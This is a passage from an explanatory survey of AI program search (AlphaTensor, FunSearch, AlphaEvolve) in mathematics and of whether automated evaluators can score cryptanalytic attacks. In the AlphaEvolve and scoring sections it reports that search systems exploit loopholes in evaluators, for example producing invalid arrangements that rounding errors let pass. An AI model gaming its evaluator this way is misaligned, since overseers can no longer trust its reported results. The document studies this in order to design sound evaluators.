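A computer can search for such schemes because each one is a way of writing a fixed array of numbers as a sum of simpler arrays. For 2 × 2 matrices the array, or tensor, has 4 × 4 × 4 cells, one for each choice of an entry from the first matrix, an entry from the second and an entry of the answer. A cell contains 1 if the product of the first two entries is one of the terms added to make the third, and 0 otherwise, so eight of the 64 cells contain 1.

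A single multiplication corresponds to a simpler, "rank-one" array. M₃ = a(f − h) goes into both right-hand entries of the answer, and three lists describe it: u = (1, 0, 0, 0) for a, v = (0, 1, 0, −1) for f − h, and w = (0, 1, 0, 1) for its destinations. Each cell of the array, written u ⊗ v ⊗ w, is the product of one number from each list. Of the four nonzero cells, one puts af in the top right corner, where it belongs, and the other three give stray terms that the other products cancel. Strassen's scheme consists of seven rank-one arrays that add up to the tensor exactly.

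A computer can check a scheme for 4 × 4 matrices almost instantly by adding up the pieces and comparing 4,096 numbers. Finding the smallest number of pieces is far harder, and Quanta Magazine (2024) noted that mathematicians had not fully solved even the 3 × 3 case.

### AlphaTensor

Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) turned this problem into a single-player game in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*. The board is the tensor. On each move, the player chooses three lists of small whole numbers, for instance between −2 and 2, and subtracts the rank-one array they produce. The game ends when every cell is zero, and the list of moves is then a correct algorithm. Each move loses the player one point, so the scheme with the fewest multiplications scores best. A player who runs out of moves receives a further penalty based on an estimate of how many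 rank-one arrays the remaining array would need, so the score of a failed game still gives some indication of how close it came.

AlphaTensor's game has more than 10¹² possible moves at each turn in most interesting cases, compared with a few hundred in Go. The system, which descends from DeepMind's chess and Go programs, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the final score, and a tree search to look a few moves ahead. The network then trains on the resulting games. It also trains on artificial puzzles made by adding up random rank-one arrays, so their solutions are known in advance. Google DeepMind (2022) reports that the system began with no knowledge of fast algorithms and rediscovered Strassen's algorithm before finding new ones.

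The best-known new scheme multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications, while applying Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49. It works only in two-element arithmetic, which uses just 0 and 1 and sets 1 + 1 = 0.

The number field sieve's linear algebra step also uses two-element arithmetic, but the scheme doesn't help there because the matrix is almost entirely zeros and is solved with methods that use this sparsity instead of multiplying full matrices. Even eliminating the linear algebra would have saved only about a tenth of the work on RSA-250.

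AlphaTensor found up to thousands of matrix multiplication algorithms for each matrix size. When the researchers rewarded speed on a particular chip instead of a low number of multiplications, it found algorithms that ran 10–20% faster than the usual ones, according to ActuIA. In cryptanalysis, a 20% speed-up would reduce security by about a quarter of a bit.

People soon improved on some of these results with simpler tools. AlphaTensor had reduced the count for 5 × 5 matrices in two-element arithmetic from 98 to 96. Within days Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer started from its scheme and reached 95. They went on to publish a method called flip graphs, which uses no neural network. It looks for two pieces that share a list, then rewrites them:

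u ⊗ v ⊗ w + u ⊗ v′ ⊗ w′ = u ⊗ (v + v′) ⊗ w + u ⊗ v′ ⊗ (w′ − w)

Each flip changes the pieces but not their sum, so the scheme remains correct. After many random flips, two pieces may share two lists. They then merge into one, which saves a multiplication. By 2025, a version that exploits symmetry had reduced the 5 × 5 count to 93 for ordinary numbers as well. That still gives an exponent of log₅ 93 ≈ 2.816, slightly worse than Strassen's.

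The success of flip graphs suggests that much of AlphaTensor's advantage came from the problem itself, in which every candidate is easy to modify and can be checked exactly. On such problems, a random walk can compete with a sophisticated neural network.

### FunSearch

FunSearch, which DeepMind presented in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), searches for programs that build mathematical objects. Its most famous result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points with n coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points lie on a line. Lines may wrap around from 2 to 0, so three different points lie on a line exactly when they add up to a multiple of 3 in every coordinate. The largest cap sets in dimensions one to four have 2, 4, 9 and 20 points. In dimension 8 there are 6,561 points to choose from, and the largest cap set known before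 FunSearch had 496.

The language model writes a short function that gives each point a priority, instead of listing the points itself. A fixed program written by the researchers then goes through the points from highest to lowest priority and adds each one that does not complete a line. The result is always a valid cap set, and its size is the score. A poor function therefore gives a small set instead of an error, and a slightly better function usually gives a slightly larger set.

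FunSearch gives a language model a couple of the better functions found so far, and the model writes another. It keeps several separate populations of functions so that one family does not take over too early. A run may need around a million attempts. One of the resulting functions built a cap set of 512 points in dimension 8.

That result also gives large cap sets in higher dimensions. Joining every point of one cap set to every point of another gives a cap set in the combined dimension, so 512 points in dimension 8 give 512² in dimension 16, and the size grows like 512^(n/8), or about 2.181^n. More elaborate combinations do better, and FunSearch's finite constructions raised the best guaranteed growth from about 2.217^n to 2.220^n. Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt had used a short algebraic argument in 2016 to lower the upper bound from roughly 3^n to about 2.756^n, and FunSearch closed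 less than 1% of the remaining gap between the lower and upper bounds.

The functions were short enough to read, and the researchers noticed a symmetry in one of them that they used to narrow later searches. The symmetry would have been much harder to notice in a bare list of 512 points.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, extends the same idea from one short function to whole programs, sometimes hundreds of lines long. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple program to start from and an evaluator, which is a program that scores candidates. In each round the system picks some earlier programs and asks language models to modify them. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, the evaluator ranks the new versions, and only the best correct ones go back into the pool. (Homomorphic encryption allows calculations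 on encrypted data. That project sought faster code for it, not a way to break it.)

For matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve modified programs that were themselves searches. The starting program filled the lists u, v and w with random numbers, adjusted them gradually until the pieces built from them almost added up to the tensor, and rounded them to whole or half values so that a computer could check the sum exactly. AlphaEvolve rewrote the procedure for adjusting and rounding. The score depended on the fewest multiplications a program achieved and the fraction of random starts on which it achieved them. Including this fraction let AlphaEvolve favour a more reliable search even before that search had reduced the number of multiplications.

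AlphaEvolve found a scheme that multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 48 products, using complex numbers. Press reports described it as the first improvement on Strassen's method in 56 years, although Shmuel Winograd had a method with 48 products in 1968. Winograd's method relies on xy being equal to yx, which is true of numbers but not of matrix blocks, so nobody can apply it recursively. AlphaEvolve's scheme does not have this restriction.

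DeepMind tested AlphaEvolve on 54 matrix sizes. It matched the lowest known number of multiplications for 38, improved on it for 14 and did worse for two. On a separate collection of more than 50 open problems in analysis, geometry, combinatorics and number theory, it matched the best known result about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time. Every problem in the second collection had to be one whose candidate solutions could be scored, so the collection is not a random sample of mathematics.

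In June 2025, Dumas and Pernet showed in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* that AlphaEvolve's scheme does not need complex numbers, because a change of coordinates turns it into one with only rational coefficients. They did the same for AlphaEvolve's method of multiplying a 3 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 7 matrix, which takes 63 products, down from the previous best of 66. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) gives a version with smaller rounding errors.

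People also overtook AlphaEvolve on a question about how much larger the set of differences between two sets of integers can be than the set of their sums. AlphaEvolve raised the best known exponent from 1.1447 to 1.1584. Within weeks, Robert Gerbicz raised it to 1.1730 with an explicit construction far too large to find by listing candidates. *Settling the Optimal Exponent Relating Sumsets and Difference Sets* completely answers a related question, with a computer-checked proof, using a construction that Tencent's AI agent Hyra helped develop.

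The largest published trial of AlphaEvolve in mathematics is *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), in which Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner gave it 67 problems. It rediscovered most of the best known constructions and improved several, as *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) summarises. In one mode, the system looked for the best object of a single size. In another, it had to write a program that worked for many sizes, which the researchers hoped would lead to a general formula. They found that they had to design evaluators carefully because the search was very good at finding loopholes. If rounding errors in the evaluator made an impossible arrangement look valid, AlphaEvolve tended to produce it.

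Designing a good score can take a long time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions. The search software is less of an obstacle. *CodeEvolve* (2025), a similar open-source system, matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmark problems.

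### The exponent comparison

The table compares the small schemes with the methods that theorists use to bound ω.

| Method | Year | Products | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strassen | 1969 | 7 for 2 × 2 | log₂ 7 = 2.807 |
| AlphaEvolve | 2025 | 48 for 4 × 4 | log₄ 48 = 2.792 |
| AlphaTensor, two-element arithmetic only | 2022 | 47 for 4 × 4 | log₄ 47 = 2.777 |
| Victor Pan | 1982 | 36,133 for 44 × 44 | 2.773 |
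| Coppersmith and Winograd | 1990 | no fixed size | 2.3755 |
| Alman and others | 2025 | no fixed size | 2.371339 |
| Dupont and others, with AlphaEvolve | 2026 | no fixed size | 2.371177 |
| OpenAI | 2026 | no fixed size | 2.25 |

AlphaEvolve's method uses 48 multiplications where Strassen's uses 49, or about 2% fewer at each level of recursion. Halving the number of multiplications would take 34 levels, which would require matrices with 4³⁴, or about 3 × 10²⁰, rows.

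A better search for ways to multiply 4 × 4 matrices could not have reached an exponent of 2.371. Markus Bläser proved in 1999 that multiplying n × n matrices takes at least 2.5n² − 3n products, which is 28 when n = 4. A scheme with 28 products would have an exponent of log₄ 28 ≈ 2.404.

Theorists lowered the exponent further by not restricting themselves to matrices of a fixed size. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd began with an identity that computes several overlapping products with few multiplications and an arbitrarily small error. They then combined a huge number of copies of the identity and discarded the overlapping terms, leaving only separate matrix products. The exponent describes what happens as the number of copies goes to infinity, so the method does not produce a scheme for small matrices.

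Li (2026), in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, divides work on ω into inventing new frameworks and finding better ways to use an existing one. AlphaEvolve has contributed to the second kind. Researchers had already proved that any valid solution to a certain optimisation problem gives an upper bound on ω. In August 2026 Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, rewrote that problem so that modern machine-learning hardware could handle about 7 million variables instead of 25,000. This lowered the bound by 0.000097. AlphaEvolve then improved the optimisation program, which lowered the bound by another 0.000065. A few weeks later *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) reduced it by a further 0.000018.

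These improvements are tiny, but they show that program search can sometimes help with an asymptotic question, provided someone has first proved a theorem that turns it into a question with a finite score.

In early October 2026, OpenAI's models proved that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. This improvement was about 750 times as large as the one in August, and it came from a proof in a new framework instead of a program search. The proof starts from polynomial multiplication. Multiplying a polynomial with *a* coefficients by one with *b* coefficients takes only *a* + *b* − 1 multiplications, instead of the obvious *ab*, because the product is determined by its values at *a* + *b* − 1 points.

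*Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) describes how the proof exchanges these polynomial multiplications for others, with errors that vanish in the limit. Two multiplications of a polynomial f by polynomials with b coefficients can be used to compute one by a polynomial with b + 1 coefficients and one by a polynomial with b − 1. A multiplication of f by a long polynomial can be used to compute three by much shorter ones. Repeating the exchanges eventually leaves multiplications by single numbers, which are simple matrix products. If f and the other polynomials have only two coefficients each, three multiplications become five matrix products. Taking high powers then gives an exponent of ln 27 / ln(10/3), about 2.74, which is lower than the exponent of either 4 × 4 scheme. Longer polynomials and better combinations lower it to 2.25.

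*What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's October results, says the original proof supplies "no competitive finite matrix size". *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) has since given an explicit algorithm with the same exponent. Better bounds also improve other algorithms that use matrix multiplication. For example, *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) uses the new bounds to reduce some of the computing resources needed by a method for solving logic problems.

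On 24 November OpenAI's models proved that no method can do better than 9/4, so ω is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had heard colleagues say very confidently that ω was 2. He had not expected proving that ω was above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

The exponent still gives little information about multiplying small matrices. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) says the new theorem implies that n × n matrices need at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For 4 × 4 matrices that bound is 12, which is weaker than Bläser's lower bound of 28 and far below the 48 multiplications used by the best general scheme. Maier also expects no change to practical computing.

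Li's distinction also applies to factoring. The number field sieve was a new framework, and none of the recorded results from AlphaTensor, FunSearch or AlphaEvolve resembles it.

### Finite objects that prove general results

Many of these discoveries seem niche. One reduces the number of multiplications from 49 to 48, another enlarges a set from 496 points to 512, and people using much simpler methods beat several of the others within days or weeks. Few people were studying these problems full-time, so some of the gains may exist because the problems had been neglected.

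The best answer to this objection comes from complexity theory, where researchers can use a small object to prove something about problems of every size. To show that a problem is hard, they often translate a known hard problem into it, replacing each condition of the old problem with a small fixed network called a gadget. One good gadget is enough to translate every instance, however large. A computer can score a gadget by trying all the ways to label its nodes.

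Ansh Nagda, Prabhakar Raghavan and Abhradeep Thakurta used AlphaEvolve to search for such gadgets. One target was MAX-4-CUT, the problem of dividing the nodes of a network into four groups so that as many links as possible run between groups. Earlier work had shown that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always get within a factor of 0.9883 of the best answer. They lowered this factor to 0.987 with a new gadget. For the travelling salesman problem with distances that obey the triangle inequality, they raised the corresponding ratio from 117/116 to 111/110.

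The researchers also had AlphaEvolve speed up the checking program, because checking a large gadget took time exponential in its size. The new version was up to 10,000 times faster, and they confirmed the final gadgets with the original method. Program search may therefore work on a problem even if its first evaluator is too slow to be useful.

Program search has produced theorems about inputs of every size, not only curiosities, but the gains are modest. For MAX-3-CUT, AlphaEvolve's gadget gave a hardness factor of 0.9649, where lower is stronger. This beat earlier gadgets but not the 16/17, or about 0.941, that people had already proved with a purpose-built argument. In the study with Tao, AlphaEvolve found general constructions of Kakeya sets (sets that contain a full line in every direction) over finite fields. The constructions improved the smaller terms in the formula for the set's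 size but not the leading term.

In all these cases, a theorem already connected the small object to the general claim. The theorems use recursion for matrix schemes, products for cap sets and translations for gadgets. No such theorem turns a fast way to factor 60-bit numbers into a fast way to factor 2,048-bit ones. Some parts of the number field sieve do have a natural score. For example, people judge the sieve's polynomial by how often its values are smooth. A better polynomial makes the sieve faster but doesn't change the exponent in its running time.

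## Can a computer score a candidate attack?

A program search is only as good as its evaluator, so finding new attacks this way would require someone to write an evaluator for cryptanalysis. To be useful, its score has to take little computation, because a search may have to score a million candidates. It should rate a near miss above a hopeless attempt. It should also be hard to game, because a search will find candidates that exploit any mistake in the scoring code. Finally, it should indicate how well an attack would work on full-size keys, because nobody can run most candidate attacks on those.

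Small matrix multiplication schemes pass all four tests. Exact checks are quick and leave little to exploit, nearly correct schemes can earn partial credit, and a small scheme can be applied recursively to matrices of any size.

### Checking an answer and scoring an idea

In most of cryptanalysis, a correct answer is easy to recognise. *The Elliptic-Curve Discrete Logarithm Problem (ECDLP)*, an Epoch AI challenge for AI models, relies on this. The model gets a curve over a 256-bit prime field and two points, P and Q, and has to find the number x for which Q = xP. The checker computes xP and compares it with Q. Pollard's rho method would need around 2^127 steps, so a model that succeeded within an hour would probably have found a new attack or an unintended weakness in the curve. Epoch AI lists the problem as unsolved.

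This check doesn't show how close a wrong guess is. On the toy curve used earlier, where P = (5, 1), the logarithm of (0, 6) is 7. Guesses of 6 and 8 give (16, 13) and (13, 7), neither of which shares a coordinate with (0, 6). A guess of 3 is further from 7, but it gives (10, 6), which has the right second coordinate.

Larger curves are no more helpful, because a graded score for guessed keys would itself be an attack. If a computer could tell which of two guesses was nearer to the right exponent, it could keep halving the range and find a 256-bit exponent in about 256 comparisons.

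A search for attacks has to score programs instead of keys, usually by timing them on problems small enough to solve. The score can reflect small improvements, since a program can be slightly faster than the one it was modified from. But the fastest program on small keys may not be the fastest on large ones.

### How the sieves change places

The two leading factoring methods show how badly this can go wrong. *On the factorization of RSA-120* gives their running times as L[1/2, 1] for the quadratic sieve and L[1/3, 1.923] for the number field sieve. For a 200-bit number, ln N is 138.6 and ln ln N is 4.93. Leaving out the o(1) terms, the natural logarithms of the costs are:

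- quadratic sieve: (138.6 × 4.93)^(1/2) = 26.1
- number field sieve: 1.923 × 138.6^(1/3) × 4.93^(2/3) = 28.8

The difference is 2.7, so the number field sieve takes e^2.7, or about 15, times as long. At larger sizes the order reverses.

| Size of N | ln(cost), quadratic sieve | ln(cost), number field sieve | Faster method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bits | 26.1 | 28.8 | quadratic sieve, by about 15 times |
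| 512 bits | 45.6 | 44.3 | number field sieve, by about 4 times |
| 1,024 bits | 68.3 | 60.1 | number field sieve, by over 3,000 times |

A search that scored programs on 200-bit numbers would discard the better algorithm. But 200 bits is a natural size for the test, because a good program factors such numbers quickly enough for a search to try many candidates.

According to the formulas, the quadratic sieve and the number field sieve break even near 413 bits, or 124 decimal digits. The crossover is lower in practice. *Smooth Subsum Search* (Hittmeir, 2023) states that the quadratic sieve is still considered the most efficient method up to around 100 digits. The crossover has also moved over time. In 1994, the team that factored the 129-digit RSA-129 used the quadratic sieve, although the number field sieve was already known to be asymptotically faster. An evaluator that used 120-digit numbers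 might have chosen the quadratic sieve then and the number field sieve today, simply because the software for the number field sieve has improved.

The wrong method can also have plenty of room for improvement. The largest number factored with the quadratic sieve grew from 135 digits in 2002 to 155 in July 2026, according to Paderborn University's list. Better software cut the work of factoring the 140-digit RSA-140 with this method from about 6,000 core-hours in 2020 to 1,791. A program search that started from the quadratic sieve could be rewarded for many improvements like these without getting any closer to the number field sieve.

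Some new algorithms are expected to beat older ones only on inputs too large to test. *Improved deterministic integer factorization by quadratic-image sieving* (2026) describes a change to David Harvey and Markus Hittmeir's factoring method, which uses no randomness. In the paper's model, the changed method becomes faster than the original somewhere between 700 and 800 bits. At 700 bits the original needs roughly 2^140 operations, which is too many to run, so nobody can check the crossover by timing the two methods.

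One could score the growth in running time instead of speed. According to the formulas, the quadratic sieve's running time rises about 65-fold between 150 and 200 bits and the number field sieve's about 39-fold, so the better method would score better. But low growth is easy to fake. A program that wasted an hour on every input would show almost no growth over small sizes, and a long start-up phase could have the same effect by accident.

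Speed is a good score if the aim is to make a known method faster. When Lu's agents tuned the GPU code for RSA-260, they could measure the speedup on a small part of the job, and much of it was likely to carry over to the whole.

### Elliptic curves of increasing size

ECDLP LIVE's *How fast can you break an elliptic curve?* turns the elliptic-curve problem into a public leaderboard. Its easiest curve has 36 bits and takes Pollard's rho about 2^18 steps, which a browser can manage. The 64-bit curve takes 2^32 steps. The next curve has 112 bits and takes 2^56 steps, nearly 17 million times as many. The hardest curves are ones in everyday use, including secp256k1, which Bitcoin uses for signatures and which takes 2^128 steps. For each curve, the site also lists a standard way of hashing text to a point, presumably so that nobody knows the target's logarithm in advance.

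*Brace for impact* (Dallaire-Demers, Doyle and Foo, 2025) offers a series with smaller gaps, from 6 bits to 256, on curves with the same equation as Bitcoin's. The series is meant to measure the progress of early quantum computers.

A leaderboard like this would register a real break at once, and it compares implementations of Pollard's rho fairly. But it could miss the early stages of an important advance. Suppose someone found an attack on ordinary curves with cost L[1/2, 2]. At 256 bits it would take about 2^87 steps instead of 2^128, the largest advance in the history of the problem. At 64 bits it would take about 2^37 steps, around 40 times as many as Pollard's rho. It would not become faster than rho until about 100 bits, which is in the gap between the 64-bit and 112-bit curves.

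Another drawback of very small keys is that an ordinary computer can find them almost immediately by guessing at random. Craig Gidney, a quantum computing researcher at Google, criticised a contest that had promoted the recovery of a 15-bit elliptic-curve key on a quantum computer. A key of that size has at most 32,768 possible values. One of the organisers replied that the work had followed the rules.

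### Short vectors

A computer can score attacks on lattice problems much better. Every vector has a length, so a program that finds a fairly short one can get partial credit, and a computer can quickly check that the vector belongs to the lattice.

Some lattice attacks already use this score internally. *Evolutionary techniques in lattice sieving algorithms* (2019) treats sieving as evolution, in which vectors combine and the shorter offspring survive. *Double-Structured Genetic Algorithm for Solving the SVP Based on Double Optimization* (Fukase, 2026) presents a genetic algorithm for the same problem. Both methods evolve vectors using a fixed procedure, whereas a program search would have to improve the procedure itself.

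*Discovering Lattice Reduction Strategies via Self-Play* (Malhou, Perret and Lauter, 2026) came closer to that. Its system, Delta-Star, uses reinforcement learning and a tree search like AlphaTensor's, with no language model. It starts from LLL, which works through a list of vectors and applies a fixed rule to decide when to swap two neighbours. Delta-Star replaces the rule with a neural network that chooses among four actions: move up the list, move down it, swap two neighbours, or shorten a vector by subtracting multiples of earlier ones. It receives a reward whenever a step brings the vectors closer to being short and perpendicular.

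The researchers trained Delta-Star only on 16-dimensional lattices, where it matched LLL's results with 55% of the row operations. They then tried it on larger lattices without retraining. In 64 dimensions its shortest vectors were about 13% shorter than LLL's, although BKZ still did better. An earlier attempt by other researchers to learn BKZ's block sizes had failed to generalise to higher dimensions.

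This is evidence that training with a graded score on small problems can produce a strategy that works on larger ones, but it gives an attacker little help. Delta-Star is slower than LLL in actual running time because it runs a neural network before every action. LLL is also the easy part of a lattice attack, compared with finding shortest vectors in large blocks.

The experiment also had the same difficulty as the sieves. Of the five reward formulas the researchers compared, the one based entirely on LLL's own measure of progress produced the fastest learner on the training lattices but did worse on lattices with much larger numbers, so they chose a mixture. They also tried to estimate how the computation Delta-Star needs grows with dimension, and found that a polynomial and a subexponential curve both fitted the data reasonably well. The difference between those curves can determine whether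 a cryptographic scheme is secure.

### Reduced-round ciphers

The obvious way to grade an attack on a cipher is to count the rounds it breaks. This scale has few usable values, because the computation needed to attack AES grows so steeply with each round that a computer can test a candidate on only five or perhaps six rounds.

A finer score would measure how far the cipher's output departs from random. But detecting a bias of size ε takes about 1/ε² encryptions, which is about a million for a bias of one in a thousand and about a trillion for a bias of one in a million. The score therefore takes more computation as the attack reaches rounds where the bias is fainter.

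Weakening a cipher can also create flaws that the original never had. In Fluri and colleagues' benchmark, eight or nine of each AI model's wins came from mistakes in how the ciphers were weakened. Even a genuine attack on a few rounds may depend on a pattern that disappears when the cipher has more rounds.

### Contests to shrink quantum circuits

The best evaluator in this field scores attacks designed for a kind of quantum computer that nobody has built. Shor's algorithm breaks an elliptic-curve key mainly by adding points on the curve, so designers try to make a single point addition use as few resources as possible. They count the quantum bits, or qubits, in use at one time, and the Toffoli gates. A Toffoli gate flips one bit if two others are both 1, and running it on quantum hardware takes a lot of resources. An ordinary computer can simulate the kind of circuit they use for point addition,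 even on a full 256-bit curve.

In March 2026 Google announced two new point-addition circuits for secp256k1. It kept the circuits secret but published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why. One circuit used 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, and the other used 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million Toffoli gates. Gidney, who designed them, writes that the announcement led directly to ecdsa.fail, a public contest to design better circuits. An entry's score is its number of qubits multiplied by its number of Toffoli gates, and the lowest score wins.

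Under the rules described in Ivezic's *Why the Quantum Attack on ECC Keeps Getting Cheaper* (2026), each circuit must give the right answer in 9,024 test cases and return its scratch qubits to zero. Running the circuit forwards and then backwards must restore the starting state.

Google's checker needed stricter rules. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) reports that a researcher at the security firm forged a proof that a circuit used 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, when it actually had almost 6 million of those gates. One bug let the circuit perform a Toffoli gate without adding to the count. Another let it use the same qubit as both input and output, which erased the qubit. An ordinary quantum gate can't do that. Google fixed the checker, and the bugs did not affect its scientific claims. The researcher looked for the bugs deliberately,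 but an automated search might have found them by accident and reported a false breakthrough.

Even a sound checker can lead contestants to spend effort searching for a circuit that happens to pass. The contestant vukdigital describes the contest as having a "proof-of-work core". Lowering the score by 0.4% raised vukdigital's measure of "hunt difficulty" from 12 to 30. A likely reason is that the best circuits fail on rare inputs, and Shor's algorithm can tolerate such failures. A circuit that fails once in 1,000 inputs passes all 9,024 random tests only about once in 8,000 attempts, so a contestant has to generate many versions until one passes.

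AI agents have contributed to the contest. According to Coinlive, the organiser, Sreeram Kannan, said that in one weekend two students using agents had reproduced about 80% of Google's improvement. Quantum Zeitgeist reports that the company WarpSpeed's AI system found a circuit with 1,205 qubits and 993,181 Toffoli gates. Its score of 1.2 billion is about 2.5 times better than that of either Google circuit.

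*Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, October 2026) describes a circuit that needs 893 qubits and stays within Google's limit on Toffoli gates. It is unclear whether AI helped design it.

Progress in this contest has slowed, even though it comes close to passing all four tests. Quantum Zeitgeist puts the median improvement in recent months at about 0.05% a month. Ivezic expects circuits of the present type to level off near 512 qubits, because a point has two 256-bit coordinates, and expects mostly constant-factor reductions in the number of gates. The slowdown is partly due to the scoring rules, which require every entry to be a point addition for Shor's algorithm. Someone with a completely different way to find discrete logarithms could not submit it.

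### Proofs and cost analyses as scores

An AI could still find an attack, because a candidate can be judged by calculating its running time as well as by timing a program. The inventors of the number field sieve estimated how often the values in their method would be smooth and worked out a running time from that, without first needing to beat the quadratic sieve on small numbers. A reasoning model can do the same calculation, and a search could try to lower the exponent it gets.

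Google Research's *AI as a research partner* distinguishes between using a language model to write proofs and using a tool such as AlphaEvolve to improve pieces of a proof that a program can check. OpenAI's bound on matrix multiplication came from a proof and included no small scheme that an evaluator could score. An advance in factoring could come the same way.

A Lean proof is a very good evaluator in some respects. A computer can check it with little computation, it is extremely hard to game if the theorem means what people think it means, and it can cover keys of every length. The theorem's exponent also gives a graded score. But the best attacks are often not the ones with the best proofs. Gao, Feng and Hu (2026) proved in *Discrete Gaussian Sampling Meets BDGL Decoding* that one algorithm finds shortest lattice vectors in time 2^(0.5596n), improving on their earlier 2^(0.7314n). The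 sieve that cryptanalysts worry about has no such proof but is far faster. In 400 dimensions it takes 2^117 operations, compared with 2^224 for the proven algorithm. A search that accepted only attacks with proofs would reject both this sieve and the number field sieve.

An evaluator could accept a cost analysis that states its assumptions, but then somebody has to check the analysis. Anthropic found this slow even for a single result. Two researchers spent nearly a month gaining confidence in an attack on seven-round AES that Claude had discovered in a week. A second model could check the analysis faster, but a search that tries thousands of arguments on an imperfect checker will tend to find the ones whose mistakes the checker misses.

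Combining analysis with small experiments seems more promising. The quadratic-image sieving paper does this. On numbers small enough to factor, its code checked each step of the argument and confirmed that the proportion of candidates left after sieving matched the formula. The paper then uses a cost model to estimate where the method would overtake the older one. Saarinen's test of the failed HAWK attack worked similarly, but it succeeded because the false assumption already failed in a small dimension. Such checks would miss an assumption that first failed in dimension 500.

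## Automated search for Boolean functions and S-boxes

Most of cryptanalysis has no good way to score candidate solutions automatically, but one old problem in cipher design does. Designers need small functions that resist the standard attacks, and a computer can measure this resistance exactly, on the full-size function, in a fraction of a second. Researchers have used evolutionary algorithms to search for such functions since the 1990s (*Evolving Constructions for Balanced, Highly Nonlinear Boolean Functions*, 2022). If fast, exact scoring were enough, automated search should have outdone mathematicians here long ago.

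These searches build parts of ciphers, so the results bear on codebreaking only indirectly. An attacker needs only one weakness of a kind that a designer has to remove completely.

### The Walsh transform and nonlinearity

A Boolean function takes n bits and returns one. Linear cryptanalysis, a standard attack on ciphers, approximates such functions with affine functions, which XOR some of the input bits and may flip the result. A function's nonlinearity is the minimum number of truth table entries that must change to make it affine. Higher nonlinearity makes the attacker's best approximation less accurate.

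The Walsh transform compares a function f with every linear function. For each choice w of input bits, it takes the number of inputs on which f agrees with the XOR of those bits and subtracts the number on which it disagrees:

W(w) = Σₓ (−1)^(f(x) ⊕ w·x)

nonlinearity = 2^(n−1) − ½ max |W(w)|

The function f = x₁x₂ ⊕ x₃x₄ equals 1 on six of the 16 inputs, so W(0) = 10 − 6 = 4. For any w, W(w) is the product of a sum over x₁ and x₂ and a sum over x₃ and x₄. Each sum has three terms of one sign and one of the other, so it is 2 or −2, and every W(w) is 4 or −4. The nonlinearity is therefore 8 − 4/2 = 6.

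No function of four bits does better. The squares of the 16 Walsh values always add up to 256 (Parseval's theorem), so at least one value must have size 4 or more. Functions that reach this limit are called bent, and they exist only when the number of input bits, n, is even. A fast version of the transform takes about n·2^n steps, or about 2,000 for eight bits.

An S-box outputs several bits, and an attacker can approximate the XOR of any nonempty subset of them. Eight output bits give 255 such XORs, and the S-box's nonlinearity is the lowest nonlinearity of any of them.

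The other standard attack, differential cryptanalysis, tracks how a change in the input affects the output. An S-box's differential uniformity is the largest number of inputs for which the same input change causes the same output change. In the 3-bit S-box 0, 1, 5, 6, 7, 2, 3, 4, flipping the last input bit changes the output by 1, 3, 5 or 7 (measured by XOR), each for two inputs. Every other input change also produces four output changes for two inputs each, so the differential uniformity is 2.

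### Searches for 8-bit S-boxes

The S-box in AES replaces each byte with its inverse in a field of 256 elements, then applies an affine map. It has nonlinearity 112 and differential uniformity 4, the best known combination according to *Practical Bijective S-box Design* (2013).

Simulated annealing starts from a random table instead and repeatedly swaps two entries. It keeps every swap that improves the score and occasionally keeps one that worsens it, less often as the run goes on. This helps it get past tables that no single swap can improve. John Clark and Jeremy Jacob had used it to find good Boolean functions. *The Design of S-Boxes by Simulated Annealing* (Clark, Jacob and Stepney, 2004) extended it to S-boxes and reached a nonlinearity of 102. Genetic algorithms keep a population of tables, combine the better ones and discard the rest. *On the Evolution of Boomerang Uniformity in Cryptographic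 S-boxes* (2022) reports that P. Tesař reached 104 by adding a tree search to a genetic algorithm. Later programs reach 104 in only about 50,000 steps, but searches that start from random tables usually get no higher.

Much of the progress came from changing the score. Nonlinearity itself is a poor guide because it depends only on the largest Walsh value. For example, x₁x₂ and x₁x₂x₃ ⊕ x₁x₄, as functions of four bits, both have nonlinearity 4. But x₁x₂ has four Walsh values of size 8 and twelve zeros, whereas x₁x₂x₃ ⊕ x₁x₄ has two of size 8, eight of size 4 and six zeros. Clark and Jacob used a cost that takes all the values into account:

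cost = Σ ||W(w)| − X|^R

With X = 4 and R = 2, the cost is 256 for x₁x₂, 128 for x₁x₂x₃ ⊕ x₁x₄ and 0 for a bent function, so a search can detect progress before the nonlinearity changes. In *Searching for Cost Functions*, Clark, Jacob and Stepney found that success depended heavily on the cost function, and they used a second search to find a good one.

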